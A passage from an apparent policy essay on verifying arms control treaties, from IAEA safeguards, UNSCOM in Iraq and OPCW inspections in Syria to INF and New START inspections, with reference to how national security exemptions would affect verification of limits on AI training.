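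An AI agreement could take the same approach, with one training limit everywhere but less access for inspectors to military data centres than to commercial ones. A rival would still not see everything in the military centres, but it could treat evidence of any run above the limit as evidence of a violation. Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control for military AI, concede that persuading every leading power to open its systems even partly seems "an insurmountable hurdle" at present.

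### What a suspicious sign is worth

A numerical example shows how lawful exempt work can affect a rival's judgement. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose a treaty bans certain AI training, and a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a given state is violating it. The rival then notices a suspicious sign, such as a large, heavily guarded data centre that a defence ministry refuses to discuss. This sign appears in 80 percent of violations. If the treaty has no exemption, it also appears in 20 percent of innocent cases. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation after seeing the sign is

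(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31 percent.

Suppose the treaty exempts defensive work. Many more innocent states then have guarded data centres, so this sign of a violation appears in 60 percent of innocent cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, of which 100 are violations.

| | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with the sign | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
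| Innocent cases with the sign | 180 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Chance of a violation if the sign appears | 80 in 260, or 31% | 80 in 620, or 13% |
| Chance of a violation if it does not appear | 20 in 740, or 2.7% | 20 in 380, or 5.3% |

The state is no more likely to be honest than before, even though the fall from 31 to 13 percent means the rival is less alarmed by what it sees. The sign has become weaker evidence and its absence less reassuring, so the rival's estimate stays closer to its initial 10 percent whether or not it sees the sign.

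The rival should prepare when the chance of a violation, multiplied by the loss from being caught unprepared, exceeds the cost of preparing. If the loss is four times the cost, it should prepare once the chance passes 25 percent. The rival would react to the sign if there were no exemption, but the exemption would keep it from ever reacting, so every violator would escape a response.

If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5 percent. Without the exemption, this more fearful rival would prepare only when it saw the sign, but with the exemption it would always prepare, because even the lower estimate of 5.3 percent is above its threshold. So rivals with a great deal to lose do prepare for the worst, as claimed, but the exemption makes calmer rivals too slow to react.

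The example keeps the initial chance of a violation at 10 percent, but an exemption could raise that chance by making cheating safer, or lower it by giving states a lawful way to do work they would otherwise do illegally. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms grow more common, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

### Citizens, companies and rival states

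Citizens are in much the same position as the calmer rival. They need fairly strong evidence before a court will hear them or a newspaper will accuse an agency of breaking the law. Suppose a leaked contract shows that an intelligence service has bought a model for analysing phone records. If the law exempts foreign intelligence work, the contract proves very little, and the service could use the same explanation to hide an unlawful programme aimed at citizens. But citizens do not have to see the evidence themselves if a judge or parliamentary committee they trust can see it. An exemption from publication therefore harms their confidence much less than an exemption from review.

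If a company learns that a competitor has carried out a training run above the legal limit, it cannot tell whether the competitor is breaking the law or working for the defence ministry, and it may decide that it has to exceed the limit too. The government could solve much of this problem without revealing what the military model does, by registering exempt contracts with the regulator and forbidding the contractor to reuse the results commercially. Companies would still have to trust the regulator to enforce the ban on commercial reuse.

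A rival state has the least reason to rely on a limit with an exemption, because it cannot appeal to the other country's courts or vote out that country's government, and it may lose a great deal if it guesses wrong. Narrower rules might help. Koonin rejects a comprehensive treaty as futile but supports agreements on autonomous lethal weapons with no meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. He argues that these uses are distinct enough from beneficial ones for a ban to be at least partly meaningful.

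That argument is most convincing for attacks on nuclear command systems, which have no civilian use. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a defence laboratory could say it was designing a pathogen only to test a vaccine, much as the Pentagon did with its anthrax plan in 2001. A rival would again need evidence of the work's purpose.

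## International inspectors who may look beyond declared sites

A state that accepts inspection usually starts by giving inspectors a list of its relevant sites and materials. The list is correct if everything on it is as the state describes, and complete if nothing is missing. An auditor can check that a company's accounts are correct by counting the money in its safe, but to check that they are complete, the auditor has to find out whether the company has another safe.

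The completeness of a declaration is much harder to establish. Inspectors can finish counting a declared stock of uranium, but they cannot search every building that might hold undeclared material. They also need to enter places the state left off its list, possibly to protect lawful secrets. Under a rule with a national security exemption, all the exempt work would be off the list too.

### Nuclear safeguards after 1991

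Before the Gulf War, Iraq hid its enrichment work in buildings next to those the IAEA inspected. The agency's board responded by affirming that safeguards should check that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, and inspectors began to use methods that needed no new treaty. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium that are too small to see and that scrubbing a building rarely removes completely. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows whether someone has enriched the uranium, and roughly how far.

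Sampling in North Korea in 1992 indicated that the government had separated plutonium on several occasions, not just once in 1990 as it had declared. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended that first notice a day before it took effect.

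The board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Its aim, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about uranium mines, nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, exports of specialised equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare these statements with one another, with satellite images and with other states' reports. If one country reports exporting specialised equipment to a buyer whose government never mentioned it, inspectors can ask about the discrepancy.

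They can then request "complementary access", normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, two hours' notice can be enough to see any other building there. Under this rule, the inspectors who visited Tuwaitha could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings the same afternoon. Inspectors may also choose any location in the country for environmental sampling, although a state that cannot admit them there may try to satisfy them nearby or by other means. The state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

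IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026). EEAS also reports that the IAEA has drawn its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that it found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, and is still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements. Nearly 30 years after the protocol was approved, the agency has reached that conclusion for only about two-fifths of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members.

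The protocol is voluntary, and a state that refuses access faces no automatic penalty. The agency's director reports the refusal to the board, which can call on the state to cooperate, find it in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member of the Council can veto a response.

Iran shows how long this can take. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared locations, and Iran refused. The agency's board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and inspectors got in that August and September. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. The board did not pass a resolution finding Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement until 12 June 2025. Solomon (2025) welcomed the resolution in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, on behalf of the United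 States, Britain, France and Germany. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June.

UN sanctions returned in September 2025 through a separate procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. That November, the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) was still urging the IAEA's board to give the agency's director a clear mandate to verify Iran's programme. Sampling had worked in 2020, but Iran's refusal of access had delayed inspectors by seven months, and the formal finding took almost five more years.

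### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. The IAEA's member states then asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. The Belfer Center notes that the inventory did not mention a past weapons programme. It could still have been accurate, because South Africa had to declare the material it held, and it had already taken its bombs apart and melted down the uranium.

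Inspectors began work in South Africa in November 1991. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built a small nuclear arsenal. It had completed six gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and had started a seventh. For the previous 16 months, the inspectors had been measuring uranium from these bombs, but South Africa had not officially told them that it had been used in weapons.

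Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, described the work in the agency's bulletin in 1995. After the announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team and widened its task to include assessing the state of the former weapons programme. South Africa let the team visit sites beyond those it had declared, interview former staff and examine the records of the dismantling. The inspectors also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They could not check the bombs' design drawings, because South Africa had destroyed them before the announcement.

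The main question was whether the country had made more highly enriched uranium than it had shown the inspectors. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it, so the amounts have to balance:

F × x_F = P × x_P + T × x_T

Here F is the natural uranium fed into the plant, P is the enriched product, and T is the depleted leftovers, known as tails. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. If inspectors know what went in and can measure the tails, they can calculate how much uranium-235 must have gone into the product and compare the result with the declared stock.

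Small errors in this calculation can hide enough uranium for a bomb. If inspectors misjudge the uranium-235 content of 250 tonnes of tails by one-hundredth of a percentage point, they are off by 25 kilograms, or about one weapon's worth.

The first calculations for South Africa's pilot plant showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors then worked with plant staff through years of operating records to reconstruct when the plant had run and what it had produced. Von Baeckmann and his co-authors stress that this required extensive South African cooperation over closed plants and old archives. The agency concluded that the amount the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared, and found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. This conclusion was well supported, though inspectors could not account for every kilogram.

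South Africa was an unusually easy case for inspectors. Its leaders had already given up the bombs and wanted other governments to believe it, only one plant had made uranium for the weapons, and the operators had kept their logs. A government that wanted to hide a seventh or eighth bomb could have burned the logs.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) faced a hostile government in Iraq but had exceptional powers. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to accept unconditionally the destruction of all its biological weapons and the facilities that supported them (UNSCOM, 1998). The inspectors could enter any site, copy documents, question staff, install cameras and fly their own aircraft over the country.

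Iraq at first denied that it had ever had an offensive biological programme, and UNSCOM made its breakthrough largely through paperwork. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and supporting governments. Britain's Iraq Inquiry recounts that the review tried to draw up a "material balance" of imported equipment and growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. As with South Africa's uranium, the amount that came in should match the amount Iraq had used, lost or still held.

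Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 alone, though its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Much of it came in drums far too large for a hospital laboratory, since the medium spoils soon after a container is opened. Iraq replied that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed some of it in provincial hospitals after the war.

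The inspectors could not tell from the missing nutrient which germ someone had grown in it, but the review also strengthened their suspicions about Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that Iraq said made animal feed. According to the chronology in United Nations' *UNSCOM*, Iraq admitted for the first time on 1 July 1995, in "the light of irrefutable evidence", that it had run an offensive programme. It had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, some of it at Al Hakam, but still denied having put either into weapons.

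After Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. People often credit his defection with exposing the whole programme. UNSCOM maintained in its December report (United Nations, 1995) that the disclosures confirmed what it had long believed from its analysis and inspections. Iraq had admitted producing the agents five weeks before Kamel left, which supports UNSCOM's account of production but does not show that UNSCOM could have established without him that Iraq had filled weapons with them.

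UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996 but never accepted Iraq's account as complete. Experts who met in Vienna in March 1998 judged Iraq's latest biological declaration inadequate. In 2003 inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 2.2 tonnes of growth media, and the search after the invasion found no active programme that would explain the gap. A material balance is much better at showing that an account is false than at clearing a state that has destroyed its records, even if the state is now telling the truth.

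### How much depended on defeat and sanctions

UNSCOM's right of entry came directly from Iraq's defeat. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998), given by UNSCOM's last chairman, described the commission as part of the ceasefire and an innovation in resolving conflicts. No major power has accepted anything similar in peacetime.

Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to answer questions. The Security Council had banned Iraqi oil exports, and *Unveiling the horrors* (Down To Earth, July 1995) reported that the Council would not consider easing the ban until UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had cleared Iraq. But by then Iraq had been under sanctions for almost five years and had denied the programme for most of that time. It changed its account only after inspectors had evidence it could not explain away.

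The promise of sanctions relief also became less believable in March 1997, when the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, suggested that sanctions might stay even if Iraq met its weapons obligations. After that, Iraq had less to gain from cooperating.

The detective work did not require a war. Suppliers can report what they sell, as they now do for some nuclear equipment under the Additional Protocol, and an analyst in New York or Vienna can find a mismatch. But without Iraq's defeat, UNSCOM would have had no right to enter Al Hakam, and Iraq could have ignored questions about growth media.

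### A challenge inspection, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to visit undeclared sites without a war. If state A believes that state B is making nerve agent in a fertiliser factory, it can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the treaty's inspectors, for a challenge inspection. The table follows the procedure in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

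| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | None | A names the site and explains its concern |
| Chance to stop it | 12 hours after the OPCW's Executive Council receives the request | Three-quarters of the council's members can block a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty |
| Notice to B | At least 12 hours before the team lands | B learns which site the team will inspect |
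| Watching the exits | Within 12 hours of landing | B starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Journey to the site | Within 36 hours of landing | B takes the team to the edge of the site |
| Agreeing the boundary | Up to 72 hours after that | If B proposed a wider boundary and talks fail, B's version stands |
| Entry | Within 108 hours of landing | Inspectors go in under managed access |
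| Inspection | 84 hours, unless B agrees to more | They take samples, check records and interview staff |
| Report | Final version within 30 days | The council considers whether B broke the treaty |

State B can therefore have about five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. It would struggle to dismantle a production line and remove every trace of nerve agent in that time. But it could easily remove papers, especially since inspectors are not allowed to search people leaving the site or their private cars. Someone could also carry out a copy of an AI model's weights in a pocket.

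Managed access protects secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. If the fertiliser factory shares its grounds with a radar laboratory, staff can cover the radar, lock away papers and switch off computers. They can also limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals, and let inspectors choose a number of rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If B closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, such as by allowing a sample from the waste pipe.

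But Article IX, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also obliges the inspected state to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". An official who covered everything the inspectors could see would breach that duty.

### Why nobody has asked for one

The convention took effect in April 1997, and this right still appears to be unused. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. Iran denied this, and the United States never asked for an inspection to settle the matter.

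The state that requests an inspection takes most of the risk. To name a building, it may have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused state can then look for the leak. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state appears innocent even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's defence laboratories. Because no state has used the procedure, the first request would itself be a diplomatic event.

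Governments also have gentler options. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), finds that the OPCW has successfully managed a range of shortcomings with responses that include informal clarifications and technical help. These work well when a government forgot to declare a chemical plant, but a government that is hiding one can give a false clarification.

On 14 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. Inspectors could have tested the allies' claims about the buildings before the strikes destroyed them.

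That criticism is fair if the aim was to establish what the sites were for. The allies mainly wanted to deter further attacks, which an inspection might not have done. Meeting the treaty's time limits would also have depended on a government at war. An OPCW team investigating the Douma attack arrived in Damascus on the day of the strikes but did not reach the town, a short drive away, for another week.

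The right to request an inspection might still discourage cheating, because a state can't be certain that its neighbours will never use it. But no state has made a request in almost 30 years, so a government planning a hidden plant could reasonably bet that its neighbours won't make one.

### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, brought the United States close to air strikes. Inspectors had broader rights there than in a challenge inspection, since any party to the treaty could name a suspected site and the OPCW's director-general would normally send a team. They verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that Syria shipped out. The declaration was therefore largely correct about the facilities and chemicals it listed.

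Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the inspectors knew it. From 2014 they recorded 26 unresolved issues, of which 19 were still open in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to resolve the open issues and declare what it still had. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, but this did not lead to the missing weapons either.

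Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the new government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May an OPCW team found dozens of bombs and rockets at several locations, and Assad's government had declared neither the weapons nor the locations. Hammoud's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026) notes that some of the bombs were of the type used in a 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Four years after Syria had promised to give up its chemical weapons, its air force was therefore dropping bombs of a type the government had hidden from inspectors.

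Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions destroyed under verification since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

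Russia's delegate replied at the same meeting that the OPCW had politicised and dragged out the Syrian file for more than ten years. The discovery counts heavily against that view, because it showed that Syria was hiding munitions, as the inspectors had spent those years saying it probably was.

Even when a government cooperates, it is hard to prove that its declaration is complete. The OPCW has information on more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria declared, and had visited just over 20 by May 2026. Inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks that spring because of fighting in the region. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The old government had also failed to report nuclear material to the IAEA, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). France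 told the Security Council in June that the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

Syria is the clearest evidence that inspectors can detect an incomplete declaration and still be unable to correct it. Inspectors learned from sampling, interviews and document checks that something was missing, but they found the undeclared bombs only 12 years later, after a change of government.

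### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to verify it from 1995 to 2001. The draft would have required them to declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites, and a party could have requested a short-notice investigation of a suspected site. These measures would have provided some check on whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

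On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not increase confidence that states were complying, and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The talks worked by consensus, so one objection was enough to stop them.

Mahley's doubt about detection was partly justified. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but bacteria multiply, so a stolen or hidden test tube can become a large stock within weeks. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same fermenter, and a crew can sterilise it overnight. Even so, a military-scale programme needs nutrients, equipment and staff, and UNSCOM had caught Iraq through its purchases. Visits would have been unlikely to find a single secret laboratory, but they would have made a network like the Soviet one, with 40 to 50 facilities, much harder to sustain.

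Without inspectors, an innocent state also has trouble clearing its name. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Western governments called the accusation disinformation, and only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. No standing body could inspect the laboratories and publish a finding that both sides had agreed in advance to accept.

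President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention and would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or whether it would include any right to visit sites.

More than a year later, no design, draft text or trial of the system appears to be public. Diplomats have continued to discuss compliance in a working group that the parties set up in 2022. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures should cover risks from AI, and threats to farming and equipment as well as to people. Lewis (2026) considers a related idea in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an international agreement to control the use of AI for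 making biological weapons, and dismisses it as "disconnected from reality".

AI could plausibly help with the analysis UNSCOM did by hand in 1994. A system that compared suppliers' sales with each country's laboratories and hospitals might flag 17 missing tonnes of growth medium within days. It would need records that most governments do not share, and rivals would want to know who had trained it. If the United States ran the system, Russia would probably treat its findings as American intelligence. A flagged shipment would not prove a violation either, so someone would still have to inspect the factory. The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have let inspectors do that.

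## Mutual inspection between military rivals

Soviet and later Russian officers inspected American missile sites for 13 years, while American officers inspected sites on the other side. This had just ended when the United States rejected visits to its biodefence laboratories in July 2001. The missile inspections covered the kind of work that a national security exemption usually protects. The treaties behind them could not have exempted military activity, because that was all they limited.

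### Satellites and the promise not to interfere

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection, which it regarded as cover for spying. The missile limits of 1972 therefore relied on "national technical means": satellites, radars and listening stations that work from outside the other country's territory. Both governments would have run these systems without any treaty, as Woolf (2011) points out in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The treaties added a promise by each side not to interfere with the other's systems or hide weapons in ways that would impede verification.

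Satellite monitoring was the easiest form of inspection to accept. It required no foreign inspectors on either side's territory, and both sides had satellites they wanted to protect. It also suited the weapons, because missile silos take a long time to dig and can be counted in satellite images.

Satellites cannot show what is under a roof or how many warheads a missile carries. According to Woolf, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if US monitoring could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. When each side was allowed more than a thousand missiles, a few hidden ones would have changed little, so satellites were good enough. A complete ban needed closer checks, because even a small hidden force would leave one side with weapons the other had given up.

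### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 of these missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, despite its name. An inspector who found a banned missile did not have to establish what it carried or what it was for. A working SS-20, the main Soviet missile of this class, had no lawful use after the deadline, unlike a gram of anthrax.

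American officials had long demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site. After Gorbachev signaled in 1987 that he might accept this, they dropped the demand because it would also have let Soviet inspectors into American intelligence facilities and weapons plants. The final treaty confined inspectors to listed sites. In the first 90 days they checked the declared data at 133 sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side, including bases in allied countries. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five.

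Published totals for INF Treaty inspections conflict. Ambassador Stephen Steiner, quoted in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), counted 540 American inspections and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successors. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gave 851 and 540, respectively. Since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, the fact sheet probably lists the overall total as the American one. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* reported 770 and 440. In all three, the Americans made more inspections, as expected given that the Soviet side had four times as many sites.

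### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The treaty banned the SS-20 but still allowed the SS-25, because its range was intercontinental. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. The Soviet Union had assembled both at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. An American who saw a canister leave the plant could not have told which missile was inside.

For this reason the American negotiators insisted on a permanent watch at the plant, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. An official American history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, describes how it worked. Up to 30 inspectors could watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. When a railcar big enough for an SS-20 came out, they could weigh it, measure it and scan the missile inside.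 The missile's second stage would be 2.87 metres long if it was an SS-20 and 3.07 metres long if it was an SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look inside its opened canister.

The permitted missile differed from the banned one by 20 centimetres, and inspectors could measure this without learning much about how well the missile worked. That made the monitoring tolerable for the Soviet armed forces. But even a ban this simple can require a lot of inspection work if it permits a single missile that looks like a banned one.

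The Soviet Union got its own permanent post at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States was not making anything there that resembled a banned missile, and according to the same history, it offered the plant "for reasons of reciprocity". Soviet inspectors probably learned little about American compliance at Magna, but the post let Soviet officials tell their generals that the Americans had accepted the same intrusion.

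### Counting the weapons that remained

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, applied similar methods to long-range weapons, which both sides intended to keep. Inspectors could no longer treat every missile as a violation, so they had to establish how many there were. Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011. The table compares the two treaties, drawing on the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

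| | START I (1994–2009) | New START (2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for each side | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,550 deployed warheads |
| How the sides counted warheads | An agreed number for each type of missile or bomber | The actual number on each missile; one for each bomber |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile missiles only | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
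| Check on the Votkinsk plant | American inspectors at the gates | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |

Under New START, the two sides kept a shared database listing the location and identifying number of each weapon. An inspection team named the base it wanted to see only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving weapons there. If the inspectors found a different missile in a silo from the one listed in the database, or one with no number, the host would have to explain it.

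Inspectors could visit only declared bases, but the numbers made hidden missiles hard to use. The owner would have had to store, move and maintain them elsewhere, and a single satellite photograph might have revealed them.

The inspectors counted the warheads on a missile by looking at its uncovered front section. The warheads were among the most secret objects either country owned, and the host could cover each one first. This managed access let the inspectors see how many warheads there were but not how they were built.

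New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Both used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, and by the following year they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces. Over the life of the treaty, the two sides carried out 328 inspections. They tended to keep pace with each other. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in 2012 that if the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

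Each side got information it could not get from satellites. Woolf quotes Senator Jon Kyl, who later led the opposition to New START, warning in 2009 that the end of START I would deprive the United States of "a significant source of information" about Russian forces. The inspections also posed little of the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, because each side already knew where the other's silos were, and an inspector at a naval base learned nothing about where submarines were hiding at sea.

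The monitoring at Votkinsk was the main exception to this balance and the first part of the system that Russia gave up. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* notes that it continued under START I after 2001, while nobody monitored Magna under that treaty. The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, and Russia refused to restore it in New START.

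### The biological visits

The United States, Britain and Russia used mutual visits to try to settle doubts about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002).

The biological weapons visits began before the 1992 Trilateral Agreement. Gorbachev invited an American and British team to four civilian institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. The Soviet side had asked for return visits, and that December its team toured three American sites with links to the old weapons programme and a company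 that made vaccines for the army. The team saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

In September 1992 the three governments formalized the process. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) shows that the governments left military sites to a working group, which was to consider visits "on a reciprocal basis". An American official quoted in Dybvik's *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (1992) said the United States would accept Russian visits to its civilian laboratories only if the first visits to Russia went well. So the two sides already understood reciprocity differently.

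American and British teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, including a return to Obolensk. At three of the sites they found evidence of work since 1975 that was hard to explain as civilian, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. But they had only four visits, and Russia treated neighbouring facilities as separate sites, so inspecting a neighbouring facility would have meant giving up a visit elsewhere.

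Russian teams then went to two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States, and to a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly believes that the industry's anger helped lead the United States to reject the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

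The process ended over access to military sites. According to Kelly, the civilian institutes were at the edge of the Soviet programme, so the teams needed to see the Defence Ministry's laboratories. Russia never let them in. Talks on the rules for such visits went on through 1994 and made little progress after that. The Russian foreign minister sent the last letter in April 1996, and the United States did not answer it.

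Kelly thinks reciprocity caused much of the damage to the process, because investigating a suspected violator is inherently one-sided. Each return visit moved attention from Russia's recent programme to American and British ones that had ended decades earlier. He admits that reciprocity also kept the process going, since Russian officials might not have opened their sites otherwise.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

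The INF inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban continued. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes what American intelligence believes happened next. Russia began to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty did not ban missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let a party test these from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been lawful for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been lawful for a short-range one. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The 9M729 also closely resembled the Iskander, a missile the treaty allowed.

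If this account is right, Russia used the few activities the treaty still permitted to hide its violation. Russia denied violating the treaty, said the missile's range was within the limit, and accused the United States of its own breaches, such as putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. Much of the American evidence is secret, but NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) confirms that the other NATO governments accepted the finding. Coats adds that Russia never answered questions about the long-range tests.

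Longer inspections would probably not have prevented this, because inspectors had rights only at the sites and plants of the 1980s missiles. The United States detected the new missile anyway and complained to Russia for six years from 2013, but Russia did not change its policy. The United States also had another reason to leave the treaty, because China had never joined and had built up a large force of the missiles it banned. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia initially said it would hold off deploying such missiles, but it cancelled that moratorium in August 2025, and both Russia and the United States are developing them again (Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

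### What is left of New START

Both sides paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The US government replied that Russian inspectors had the visas and flight permissions they needed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld most of its own notifications.

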